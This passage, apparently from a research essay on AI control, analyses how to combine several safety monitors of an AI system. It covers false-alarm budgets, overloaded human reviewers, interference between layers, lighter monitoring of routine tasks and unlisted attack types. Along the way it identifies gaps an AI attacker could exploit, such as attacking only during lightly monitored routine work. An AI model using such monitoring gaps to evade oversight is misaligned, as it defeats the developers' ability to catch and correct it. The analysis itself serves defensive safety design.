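A developer with an unlimited budget could avoid many of these choices by running every monitor all the time, but false alarms would still limit the number of monitors. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested one, two and three classifiers under a rule that raises an alarm if any of them detects a problem. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and all three together also detected 48.

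The total false alarm rate of such a set is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of all the rates. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the total constant. If a developer will tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless actions, each of two monitors can safely have a rate of 0.5%, and each of three a rate of about 0.33%. To lower the rates, the developer has to make each monitor flag less readily, so it misses more attacks. The classifier study didn't make this adjustment and describes its detection rates as upper bounds for that reason.

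Additional layers can also interfere with one another. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) reports that layers of airport security sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes provide less security together than they would separately. For example, officers watch for passengers who behave suspiciously, but screening agitates many ordinary passengers, which can hide the signs the officers are looking for.

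Monitors that share a human reviewer could interfere in a similar way. Suppose a reviewer can check 20 flags a day and lets the rest through. Monitor A raises about 20 flags a day, nearly all false alarms, and stops 85% of random attacks. Adding monitor B raises the share of attacks flagged to 96%, but if B brings another 20 false alarms a day, the reviewer can check only half the flags. The two monitors together then stop about 48% of attacks, far fewer than A alone.

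Layers can reinforce each other by sharing information. Asamov and colleagues note that an outer ring of inspection may catch little and still be useful, because the information it gathers about the current threat can guide the inner ring. Similarly, a monitor that uses little compute could flag actions for closer reading by one that uses more. But the second monitor may then read the other actions less carefully, so the two would tend to miss the same attacks.

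RAND also defends one form of unequal inspection, "trusted traveler" programmes, which give some passengers lighter screening. It argues that such a programme can improve overall security even if some terrorists manage to join, as long as the authorities spend the savings on screening everyone else more thoroughly. A developer could likewise monitor routine tasks lightly and use the savings to monitor riskier ones more closely. But an AI system that handles both kinds of task can attack only during routine ones, so this is safe only if an attack during a routine task can't do much harm.

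Redundant components may give attackers more points of entry and so increase the overall risk, as Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) note in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*. A second monitor, for example, is another system that reads the developer's confidential data.

### Types that nobody has listed

The worst-case joint miss rate covers only the types of attack that the developer has thought of. Suppose there is a third type, too rare to appear in any test, of which A and C each miss 90% and B misses 20%. Assuming independence again, A and C both miss 81% of these attacks, while A and B both miss 18%. The worst case is now 81% for A with C and still 30% for A with B, so the developer who chose C because of the 6% figure picked the wrong pair. Tailoring a set of monitors to known weaknesses may therefore leave it exposed to other attacks, which is a reason to keep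 some separation and forced difference as well.

Dividing attacks into more types makes it less likely that a type the monitors often miss stays hidden, but it leaves fewer test attacks for each type. Suppose the true joint miss rate is 5% for each of 20 types, and the developer tests each type with ten attacks. There is about an 83% chance that, for at least one type, both monitors will miss the same two or more attacks. The worst type will then appear to have a joint miss rate of at least 20%. The developer should therefore test that type again with new attacks before replacing a monitor, as with the weakest tasks in a pool.
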